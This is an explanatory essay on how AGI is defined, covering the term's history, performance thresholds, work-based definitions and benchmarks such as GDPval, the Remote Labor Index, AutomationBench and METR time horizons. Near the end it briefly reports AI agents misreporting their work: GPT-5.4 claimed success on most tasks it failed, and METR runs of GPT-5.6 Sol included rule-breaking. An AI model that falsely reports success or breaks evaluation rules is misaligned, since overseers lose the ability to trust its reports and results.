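# Definitions of AGI: a level of capability or a distinct kind of intelligence

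## Where does the term AGI come from, and what are its three main senses?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence that covers a wide range of tasks, as human intelligence does. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, a system built for or limited to one task or a small family of tasks, such as a spam filter or a chess program. Most people who use the term AGI accept that contrast but agree on little else about it.

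Some use "AGI" for a level of performance, which a machine reaches when it does as well as people on a stated range of tasks. Others mean a particular kind of mind, with some capacity (usually for learning) that lesser systems lack. Still others mean only that a system is general rather than narrow, however well it performs. The same machine can therefore qualify as AGI in one sense but not in another. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived with language models some years ago. In the same article, OpenAI suggests that AGI has arrived or nearly arrived with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, while the AI researcher Joscha Bach holds that today's machines do not yet qualify.

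### An old aim gets a new name

The goal of building AGI is decades older than the term. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the proposal to August 31, 1955. The founders of the field wanted to build thinking machines comparable to people, but they did not succeed. In the 1970s and 1980s, as Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mainstream researchers turned to problems in single domains and to special-purpose solutions. Much of that work achieved its narrower goals. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

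The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. People set the pace of an arms race, he argued, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, so a military production system that could run without them would be far more dangerous. He used the term for the machines that would replace them. He defined such a system as one that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable almost anywhere in industry or the military that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as it could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

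The AI researchers who made the term famous had not read him. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran AI companies, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build broadly capable machines. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this would be too controversial, and he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. "Strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil favored, implied that all other AI, including Deep Blue, was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis of John Searle's about whether a computer can have a mind. Goertzel emailed his friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

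Goertzel described more of the discussion in AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. The group considered "broad AI" and "wide AI". Pei Wang, a computer scientist now at Temple University, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which matches the Chinese word order. "Artificial general intelligence" won partly because psychologists already spoke of general intelligence, or the *g* factor, which they try to measure with IQ tests.

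The participants give different accounts of who coined the term. Goertzel's written account names Legg, but on the podcast he said it was either Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Voss told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on it together. The group was using the term by the summer of 2002. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter posted online on August 22 of that year, uses "AGI" throughout and gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2005 according to Goertzel and 2006 according to Wang. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after the group had settled on the name.

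### From a field of study to a kind of machine

At first the term did more to bring researchers together than to define a concept. Goertzel and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which Wang says drew around 40 researchers, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many AI researchers had ambitions to build general AI but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He also said that one of his main goals was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He kept the conferences neutral about method and open to logicians, neuroscientists and anyone else with a serious approach. This probably helped build a community, but it did little to settle what the term meant, and Wang reports that the participants had no consensus on what AGI was. Many of them took it to mean what "AI" had originally meant, with the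 G added to distinguish it from work on specific problems.

Not everyone welcomed the addition of "general". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, calling the term "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, even though some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

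Legg thinks the trouble started when people began using the term differently. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalled proposing it as the name of a field of study. People online then began to ask when "we" would have AGI, which treated it as a category of machine. Used that way, the term needed a definition, and nobody had supplied one. Legg said it was perhaps a mistake not to have written one.

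Other people filled the gap with their own definitions, which changed over time. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the early hope was for machines that could do broadly what humans do, including physical tasks. When robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Forecasts of AGI from 2005 and 2025 may therefore refer to different kinds of machines, even if both use the term "human-level".

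### Some vocabulary for current systems

Most arguments about AGI now concern large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Engineers train it on text until it is good at predicting the next word. As Musser explains, predicting well requires knowing grammar and a lot about the world, and models trained this way turned out to do many things nobody had trained them for directly.

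An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. In current agents, a language model chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses the next action. The software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act is called the harness.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks consist of questions written for machines, while others are human exams such as the bar exam. Mitchell objects in Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score may still be unable to do what a person with that score could do, because the exam does not separate flexible ability from recall of training data. Scores also depend on the harness, which is the interface between the questions and the model. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, scores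 on one set of questions differed by as much as 37 percentage points depending on the harness. A claim about AGI that rests on benchmark scores therefore applies to a model in a particular harness.

### Three senses of the term

Legg's own definition treats AGI as a level of performance, regardless of how the system gets its answers. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He told Google DeepMind that he would test for it by assembling a large suite of tasks with known human results and checking whether the system reaches typical human performance on all of them. A single failure would disqualify the system, so one that writes good contracts in 150 languages but cannot count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram is not AGI, since most people can count them.

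Voss's 2002 chapter is an early statement of AGI as a kind of mind. Voss defines general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything (in principle)", and its mark is the ability to acquire and improve skills rather than the possession of many. He put this ability on a continuum from hard-coded responses through animals to people, and his own project aimed at roughly animal level. On his view, a machine that could learn as well as a dog could be an early AGI even if it could not read or hold a job, while an encyclopedic machine that could learn nothing new would not be one. Other people associate AGI with qualities other than learning. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that some who say "AGI" are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

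The remaining sense of AGI, as a class distinct from narrow AI, is closest to the view the conference founders shared. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, describe AGI research as work that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not restricted to a narrow set of problems, and they set no required level of performance in that description. Musser illustrates the distinction with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. On this reading, quality is a separate dimension from generality, so a general system counts as AGI even if it performs poorly.

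Wang lists several standards that researchers use for how general a system must be. One is the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve. Another is the ability to solve every computable problem, which some mathematical models can do in theory, but those models are impossible to build. He also notes that no AGI researcher has proposed a machine that can solve everything, although critics like to attack that idea.

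A system could count as AGI in one sense but not in another. Suppose a company builds an office assistant called Clerk, which matches or beats the median adult on every one of 1,000 desk tasks, from tax returns to translation. But its makers stopped updating it when training ended, and it remembers nothing from one day to the next, so if somebody teaches it the firm's odd filing system on Monday, somebody has to teach it again on Tuesday.

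Clerk is AGI if the term means median adult performance on those 1,000 tasks. It is not AGI in Voss's sense, which requires the capacity to keep acquiring skills, regardless of how much knowledge it already has. If AGI just means "not narrow", Clerk qualifies easily and would have qualified with half the score. Three people could therefore reach these different verdicts while agreeing on all the facts about Clerk.

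The performance verdict also depends on which tasks the test includes. Clerk fails if we add one more, such as getting better at an unfamiliar job over a month. Legg would add it. In the 2025 interview he listed continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after training has ended, among the ordinary human abilities that AI systems still lacked. A performance definition that includes this task can therefore rule out the same machine as a kind-of-mind definition, which is some reason to think the two senses are less opposed in practice than in principle.

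### Neighboring terms

Three other terms are often used interchangeably with AGI, which causes confusion. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of experts for machines that match or beat human workers at tasks or professions, though the wording varies by survey. Unlike AGI, HLMI is defined by comparison with human workers, and under some wordings a large collection of separate narrow machines could qualify even if none of them were general.

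Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by the size of its effect on the economy or society, whatever abilities produce it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI and it does the work. Transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Legg points out that AGI in his minimal sense need not transform anything at once. The typical person won't invent the successor to quantum theory, and a machine that only matches the typical person might not either.

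Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so it differs from AGI in degree. Legg places it at the top of a scale, above minimal AGI and full AGI, the latter of which covers everything human minds have achieved, including exceptional feats. He admits that every exact definition of superintelligence he has tried has had significant problems. Many writers don't distinguish the two terms by degree. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, introduces them as synonyms, which would make any AGI vastly superhuman by definition. Most of the people who coined the term AGI did not mean that.

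The systems now in dispute are much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Huxiu reports that, according to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, GPT-6 Astra can work on a complex project for days on its own. It also reports that an internal version solved ten open problems in mathematics, with proofs a computer can check step by step. In unfamiliar puzzle games, without being told the rules, the model made up its own shorthand and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, though it did not use that shorthand in later tasks.

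## What must a performance threshold for AGI specify?

Performance definitions of AGI usually amount to a phrase such as "as good as a human at most tasks", which can't be tested as it stands. A tester would first have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and the score that counts as matching them. The tester would also need a rule for combining the results into one verdict, and would have to set the time, cost, failure rate and help the machine is allowed. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds several of these choices implicit in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and argues that they largely determine the verdict.

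### The five choices

OpenAI defines AGI by performance on economically valuable work, while Legg defines it by performance on ordinary cognitive tasks. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so a test using either kind of task covers only a sample.

The choice of comparison group matters most for specialist skills. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a machine only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English essays are compared with those of literate, fluent English speakers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most adults in the world read no Hungarian, so a machine that knew a few hundred Hungarian words would beat the median adult but fall far below the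 median reader of Hungarian.

The passing score is set relative to the chosen group, usually as a percentile, which is the share of the group that a score beats. Burnell and colleagues measure ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and describe two hypothetical machines, one that scores above the median on all ten and one that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. They prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty around a best score is hard to quantify.

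Averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) averages its results into a single AGI Score, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such an average can look good even when a system has a catastrophic deficit in long-term memory. Requiring a system to pass on every faculty avoids this problem, but most people would fail if the pass mark were the human median. A randomly chosen person has an even chance of beating the median on any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would beat it on all ten. The true share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but a machine that is median at everything would still outdo most people on at least one faculty.

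The test conditions can matter as much as the score. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Tools can change what a test measures. If the system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools. Reliability is easy to miss because a single run doesn't reveal it. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time, if its errors are independent and it can't correct them.

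*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full set of conditions in its definition of superintelligence. It notes that people do better as their technology improves. In the extreme, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To rule this out, the paper compares the machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine should do better in a tenth of the time or less. The paper's definition of AGI is much looser, requiring only median human level on most cognitive tasks.

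### Levels of AGI

That looser definition comes from the framework of Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew up six principles. One is to judge capabilities and ignore processes, so a machine need not think as people do or have consciousness, for which there is no agreed test. Another is to require depth as well as breadth, which excludes a machine that attempts everything but is often wrong. Physical skills are optional, but a general system needs metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

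Under the other principles, a machine qualifies by showing what it can do, even if nobody deploys it, since legal or social obstacles might keep a capable machine out of use. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The table of stages has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. The group placed the examples using its own approximate ratings, and the general column reflects the systems available in 2023.

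| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
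| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (superintelligence) |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does much better on some. It rated the leading language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. It treats Competent AGI as the best match for many older definitions, including Legg's.

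Autonomy has a separate scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 1 a person uses AI as a tool for minor parts of a job, at level 3 the two collaborate as equals, and at level 5 the AI acts on its own. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A hospital could own an Expert AGI and use it only to answer doctors' questions.

The framework has numerical cut-offs for performance but none for breadth. Morris and colleagues did not provide a set of tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, whether some are compulsory, or whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But the levels require only "most" tasks, which could mean 51 percent or 95 percent.

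Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, so dividing systems into narrow and general gives forecasters too little information about a system's likely impact. Their scale runs from G.0 (no ability in any domain) through G.1 (a single task), G.2 (a family of related tasks), G.3 (several domains that need different abilities) and G.4 (the majority of human cognitive domains) to G.5 (all human cognitive domains). They put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. The intermediate levels matter to regulators because a general system can spread risks from one domain to another, while a specialized one is unlikely to.

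The complaint about the two-column table is fair, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which is already a matter of degree. But the finer scale leaves the same gap, because G.4 and G.5 still mean "most" and "all", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no score for success in a domain.

### One set of results, six verdicts

Clerk, the imaginary office assistant from the previous section, matched or beat the median adult on every task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities of real systems "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Suppose a more realistic Clerk takes a test of 100 tasks. On 30 of them, it beats the best expert the testers can find. On another 58, it beats the median adult but not the expert. On the last 12, such as reading a cluttered floor plan, it does worse than the median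 adult.

Suppose also that 45 of the 58 are specialist tasks, such as drafting a patent claim. Most adults cannot do these at all, and Clerk does them worse than the median person who can.

| Rule | Tasks passed | Tasks needed | Is Clerk AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks, median adult | 88 | 51 | Yes |
| 90 percent of tasks, median adult | 88 | 90 | No |
| All tasks, median adult | 88 | 100 | No |
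| Most tasks, median adult with the skill | 43 | 51 | No |
| Most tasks, top expert | 30 | 51 | No |
| All tasks, top expert | 30 | 100 | No |

Clerk would do better if the threshold averaged its percentiles across tasks. If its percentile among all adults is 100 on the 30 best tasks, 75 on the next 58 and 10 on the last 12, its average is 74.7, well above the median. Even if its percentile were zero on all of the last 12, the average would fall only to 73.5.

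The right rule depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to replace a whole job should use "all", because somebody still has to do the 12 tasks that Clerk does badly. A regulator worried about misuse might care more about the 30 tasks on which Clerk beats every expert, and should stay concerned about them even if Clerk fails five of the six tests.

### Is generality relative to a distribution of tasks?

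The table gives every task equal weight. If the testers instead weighted each task by the time it takes up in an ordinary office, and the 12 tasks that Clerk does badly filled 60 percent of the day, Clerk would pass tasks that make up only 40 percent of the work. With the same results, it would then fail the one rule it had passed.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds a formal argument on this kind of dependence. In the paper's framework, nobody can say whether a system is AGI without first fixing a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them (how likely each one is to come up), a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, time and tools. Breadth then has an exact meaning:

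P(score on a randomly drawn task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the passing score and δ is the tolerated failure rate. With δ at 10 percent, the system must pass at least 90 percent of the time on tasks drawn from the chosen distribution. The definition also requires eight other properties, including learning within a task, transfer between tasks, robustness and well-calibrated confidence. These properties are also choices, and some are odd. For example, one requires that access to tools improve the system's average score, which excludes a machine that already does everything perfectly without them.

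The central theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a task the system does well and a task it does worse, and puts all the probability on one or the other. This shows that the distribution matters, but a single task hardly tests generality, so the proof leaves open whether the classification can also change between two broad, sensible distributions. Clerk's case shows that it can, although only because Clerk's failures happened to fall on very common tasks.

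Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy AGI status. The proof moves probability onto a task the system fails, but it works only if the amount moved is larger than the tolerance, δ. If δ is 10 percent, that is not a small change. A system well below the limit is also safer than the claim suggests. If it fails 2 percent of tasks, moving less than 8 percent of the probability cannot push it past the limit, though moving just over 0.1 percent could do so for a system that fails 9.9 percent.

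A further theorem shows that a system's lowest possible average, across all weightings of a finite list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no claim of AGI can be independent of the distribution of tasks. But a system that passed every task on the list would pass under any weighting, so the "all" rule avoids this problem, though adding a task to the list could change the result.

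The last major result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. Even if this is right, testers can still estimate, with a margin of error, how well a particular system does on a stated distribution.

Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" when they don't specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. A forecaster can meet this objection by specifying both, for example by predicting that by 2030 a system will match the median office worker on 95 percent of office tasks, weighted by hours worked, in the same time and at the same cost. The argument counts against calling a system general without saying which tasks that covers, but it gives no reason to think that very capable general systems are impossible or far away.

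### What people use thresholds for

One use of a performance threshold is to measure progress. Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and policymakers a common way to discuss self-driving cars. Two laboratories that use the same tasks and cut-offs can compare their systems, and a later test can show whether a weakness has gone away.

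Forecasts also need a threshold, because the predicted dates depend on the definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI, which the survey defined as machines that outperform people at every task. It was 2116 for full automation of labor, which also depends on economic deployment. Even with the same definition, the framing of the question could shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

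Thresholds can also trigger policy. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement to become a major risk around Expert AGI, and the most extreme risks to emerge mainly at the two levels above it, though these are conjectures. Sarma and colleagues suggest more concretely that governments revise plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Governments could use either trigger without deciding whether the system is AGI.

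One objection to setting a threshold is that capability varies continuously, so any line is arbitrary. A Clerk that passes 89 tasks barely differs from one that passes 90. Genewein and colleagues accept that intelligence is a continuum and conclude that they need no exact line, since their report requires only a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. That is reasonable for discussing long-run progress, but a law needs an exact line because somebody has to decide which side of it a system is on.

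Arbitrary thresholds can still be useful. A voting age of 18 is much easier to apply than a test of maturity, even though nobody's judgment changes overnight on their eighteenth birthday. The 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are also convenient round numbers, and they let two people check the same claim and get the same answer. A threshold like this works best when it roughly tracks something that matters and when falling just above or below it makes little difference. Having several levels helps because each threshold then matters less.

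Uneven abilities are a bigger problem than the continuum. Clerk is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so no single point on a scale describes it. Requiring expert performance on every task would still classify any system clearly, but that threshold would probably be met too late to serve as a warning, after systems that fell short of it had already changed a great deal.

Whoever sets the threshold also gains some power. As Aguilera Briones argues, the choice of threshold determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, and such an announcement can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A company that profits from a particular verdict may still propose a sensible threshold, but the public has the same reason to be cautious as when a manufacturer writes its own safety standard.

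## Can AGI be defined by the work it can do?

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of work comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a performance threshold across the tasks people do for work. Its practical advantage is that governments already record which jobs people do and what they earn. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the
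 wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A brilliant AI adviser that never acted on its own could meet that description but not the Charter's.

### The Charter, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" presumably means that nobody has to direct each step. But human employees aren't fully autonomous either, since they ask questions and their managers check their work. A fair standard might allow a machine as much supervision as a competent person gets in the same job. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from ability, but the Charter combines them, so it is unclear whether a system that could work autonomously counts as AGI if its owner doesn't let it.

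"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but costs a hundredth as much would take a lot of the professional's business without being better at translating. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Employers choose among people who can do the job, so a machine should have to beat those people. Because "systems" is plural, a thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, might together satisfy the definition.

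The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work". Suppose Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, works at a dental practice that pays $10,000 a week in wages.

| Task | Weekly wages | Physical? | Is Clerk better than the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and reminders | $700 | No | Yes |
| Insurance claims | $500 | No | Yes |
| Billing | $400 | No | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | $300 | No | Yes |
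| Letters to patients | $300 | No | Yes |
| Ordering supplies | $200 | No | Yes |
| Planning treatment | $1,600 | No | No |
| Cleaning teeth | $2,000 | Yes | No |
| Fillings, crowns, root canals and extractions | $4,000 | Yes | No |

Clerk is better than the staff at six of the nine tasks, so it outperforms them at most of the work if we count tasks. But those six tasks account for only 24 percent of the wages, so it falls far short if we weight by pay. If we leave out physical work, Clerk does six of the remaining seven tasks, and those six account for 60 percent of the remaining wages, so it meets the definition by either measure. The Charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, though many people who use the definition now have only computer work in mind.

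The result of counting tasks also depends on how finely we divide them. If the practice listed fillings, crowns, root canals and extractions separately, Clerk would do six tasks out of 12, which is no longer most. Weighting tasks by wages avoids this problem, but wages change with automation. If programs like Clerk pushed the price of bookkeeping toward zero, bookkeeping would make up less of the economy's valuable work, and being good at it would count for less. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for example at 2018 wages. Weighting by wages also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

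### Jobs and money as tests

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard, the employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This is a lower bar than outperforming people. Nilsson saw that engineers might pass the test by writing a special program for each job, so he recommended building one system that could be taught many jobs, as people are.

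A more recent version is the "drop-in remote worker", which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The agent would join a company as a new employee does, use the same software and messages, and complete projects on its own. An employer could replace a remote worker with it without changing the job. Like Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test, this standard depends on whether an employer would accept the machine in a person's place.

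Other tests ask whether an AI can make money. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers and sell to customers. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already arrived, but pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. Huang thought an agent might have a brief hit with a simple app but had no chance of building another Nvidia.

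Tests of whether an AI can earn money combine many skills and are hard to fake, but their results depend heavily on luck. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a hit, releasing 10,000 independent agents gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success, even though the typical agent earns nothing. Such tests therefore need to count the failures too.

### What today's tests find

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, measures paid work more directly. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and graders compare each machine's output with a professional's. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of the comparisons, against 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not list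 a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

The score of 84.9 percent, which looks like "most", includes ties, and the tasks are tidier than real jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to accompany real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

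The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses larger pieces of work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The projects exclude physical labor and direct contact with clients, so even a perfect score would leave out much of the economy.

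Scores are low but rising fast. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects at the launch in October 2025. A year later, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. Some of the rise probably comes from better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a setup for the mid-2026 models with larger budgets, more professional software and a second agent that criticizes the first one's drafts. Human judges are still necessary because an automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while people scored it at 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

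An agent's result on the index also depends on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by price. The average project cost $632.60, more than three times the median, because a few were very expensive. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would score 50 percent by count but earn at most about a sixth of the money. Scale Labs tracks dollars earned as well, though its headline figure is the share of projects completed.

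AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests AI agents on routine office work. Each task gives an agent a simulated company and one request, such as recording a sale and notifying the right team. In the example in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, three customers have nearly identical names, some exchange rates are out of date, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the request doesn't mention. Unlike most new employees, the agent can't ask questions. If it updates the wrong record or emails the wrong team, it fails the whole task.

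*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported that the best models scored below 10 percent in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4 percent for the model of that name. By early December, the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43 percent in human resources to 68 percent in marketing and operations. The scoring rule makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives partial credit on the same kind of task, and its top model, Gemini 4 Neon, scores 79.3 percent. The same model completes 94 percent of the individual objectives if rule violations aren't penalized.

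Partial credit is reasonable if a person will finish the job. Strict scoring is better for judging autonomy, particularly because the agents often fail to detect their mistakes. In a Zapier analysis, GPT-5.4 reported success on 84 percent of the tasks it failed. An employer would have to check everything to find those errors, which can take up much of the time the agent saved.

### Time horizons

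METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people take. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone, and the model often finishes much sooner than a person would.

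The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80 percent chance of success, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so t = h / 4^(1/β). The 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

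Real curves are fairly flat because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models also fail at some fairly short tasks, so tasks have to be much shorter before a model succeeds four times out of five.

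The figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
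| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the two with confidence, since the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Its 12-hour estimate can also give employers the wrong idea of what they could safely leave unchecked, because even at 80 percent reliability, one task in five fails. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99 percent reliability would give a horizon of around 20 seconds, though METR has too few very short tasks to measure that properly.

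METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and has published no dependable horizon for any of the newest models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the rules.

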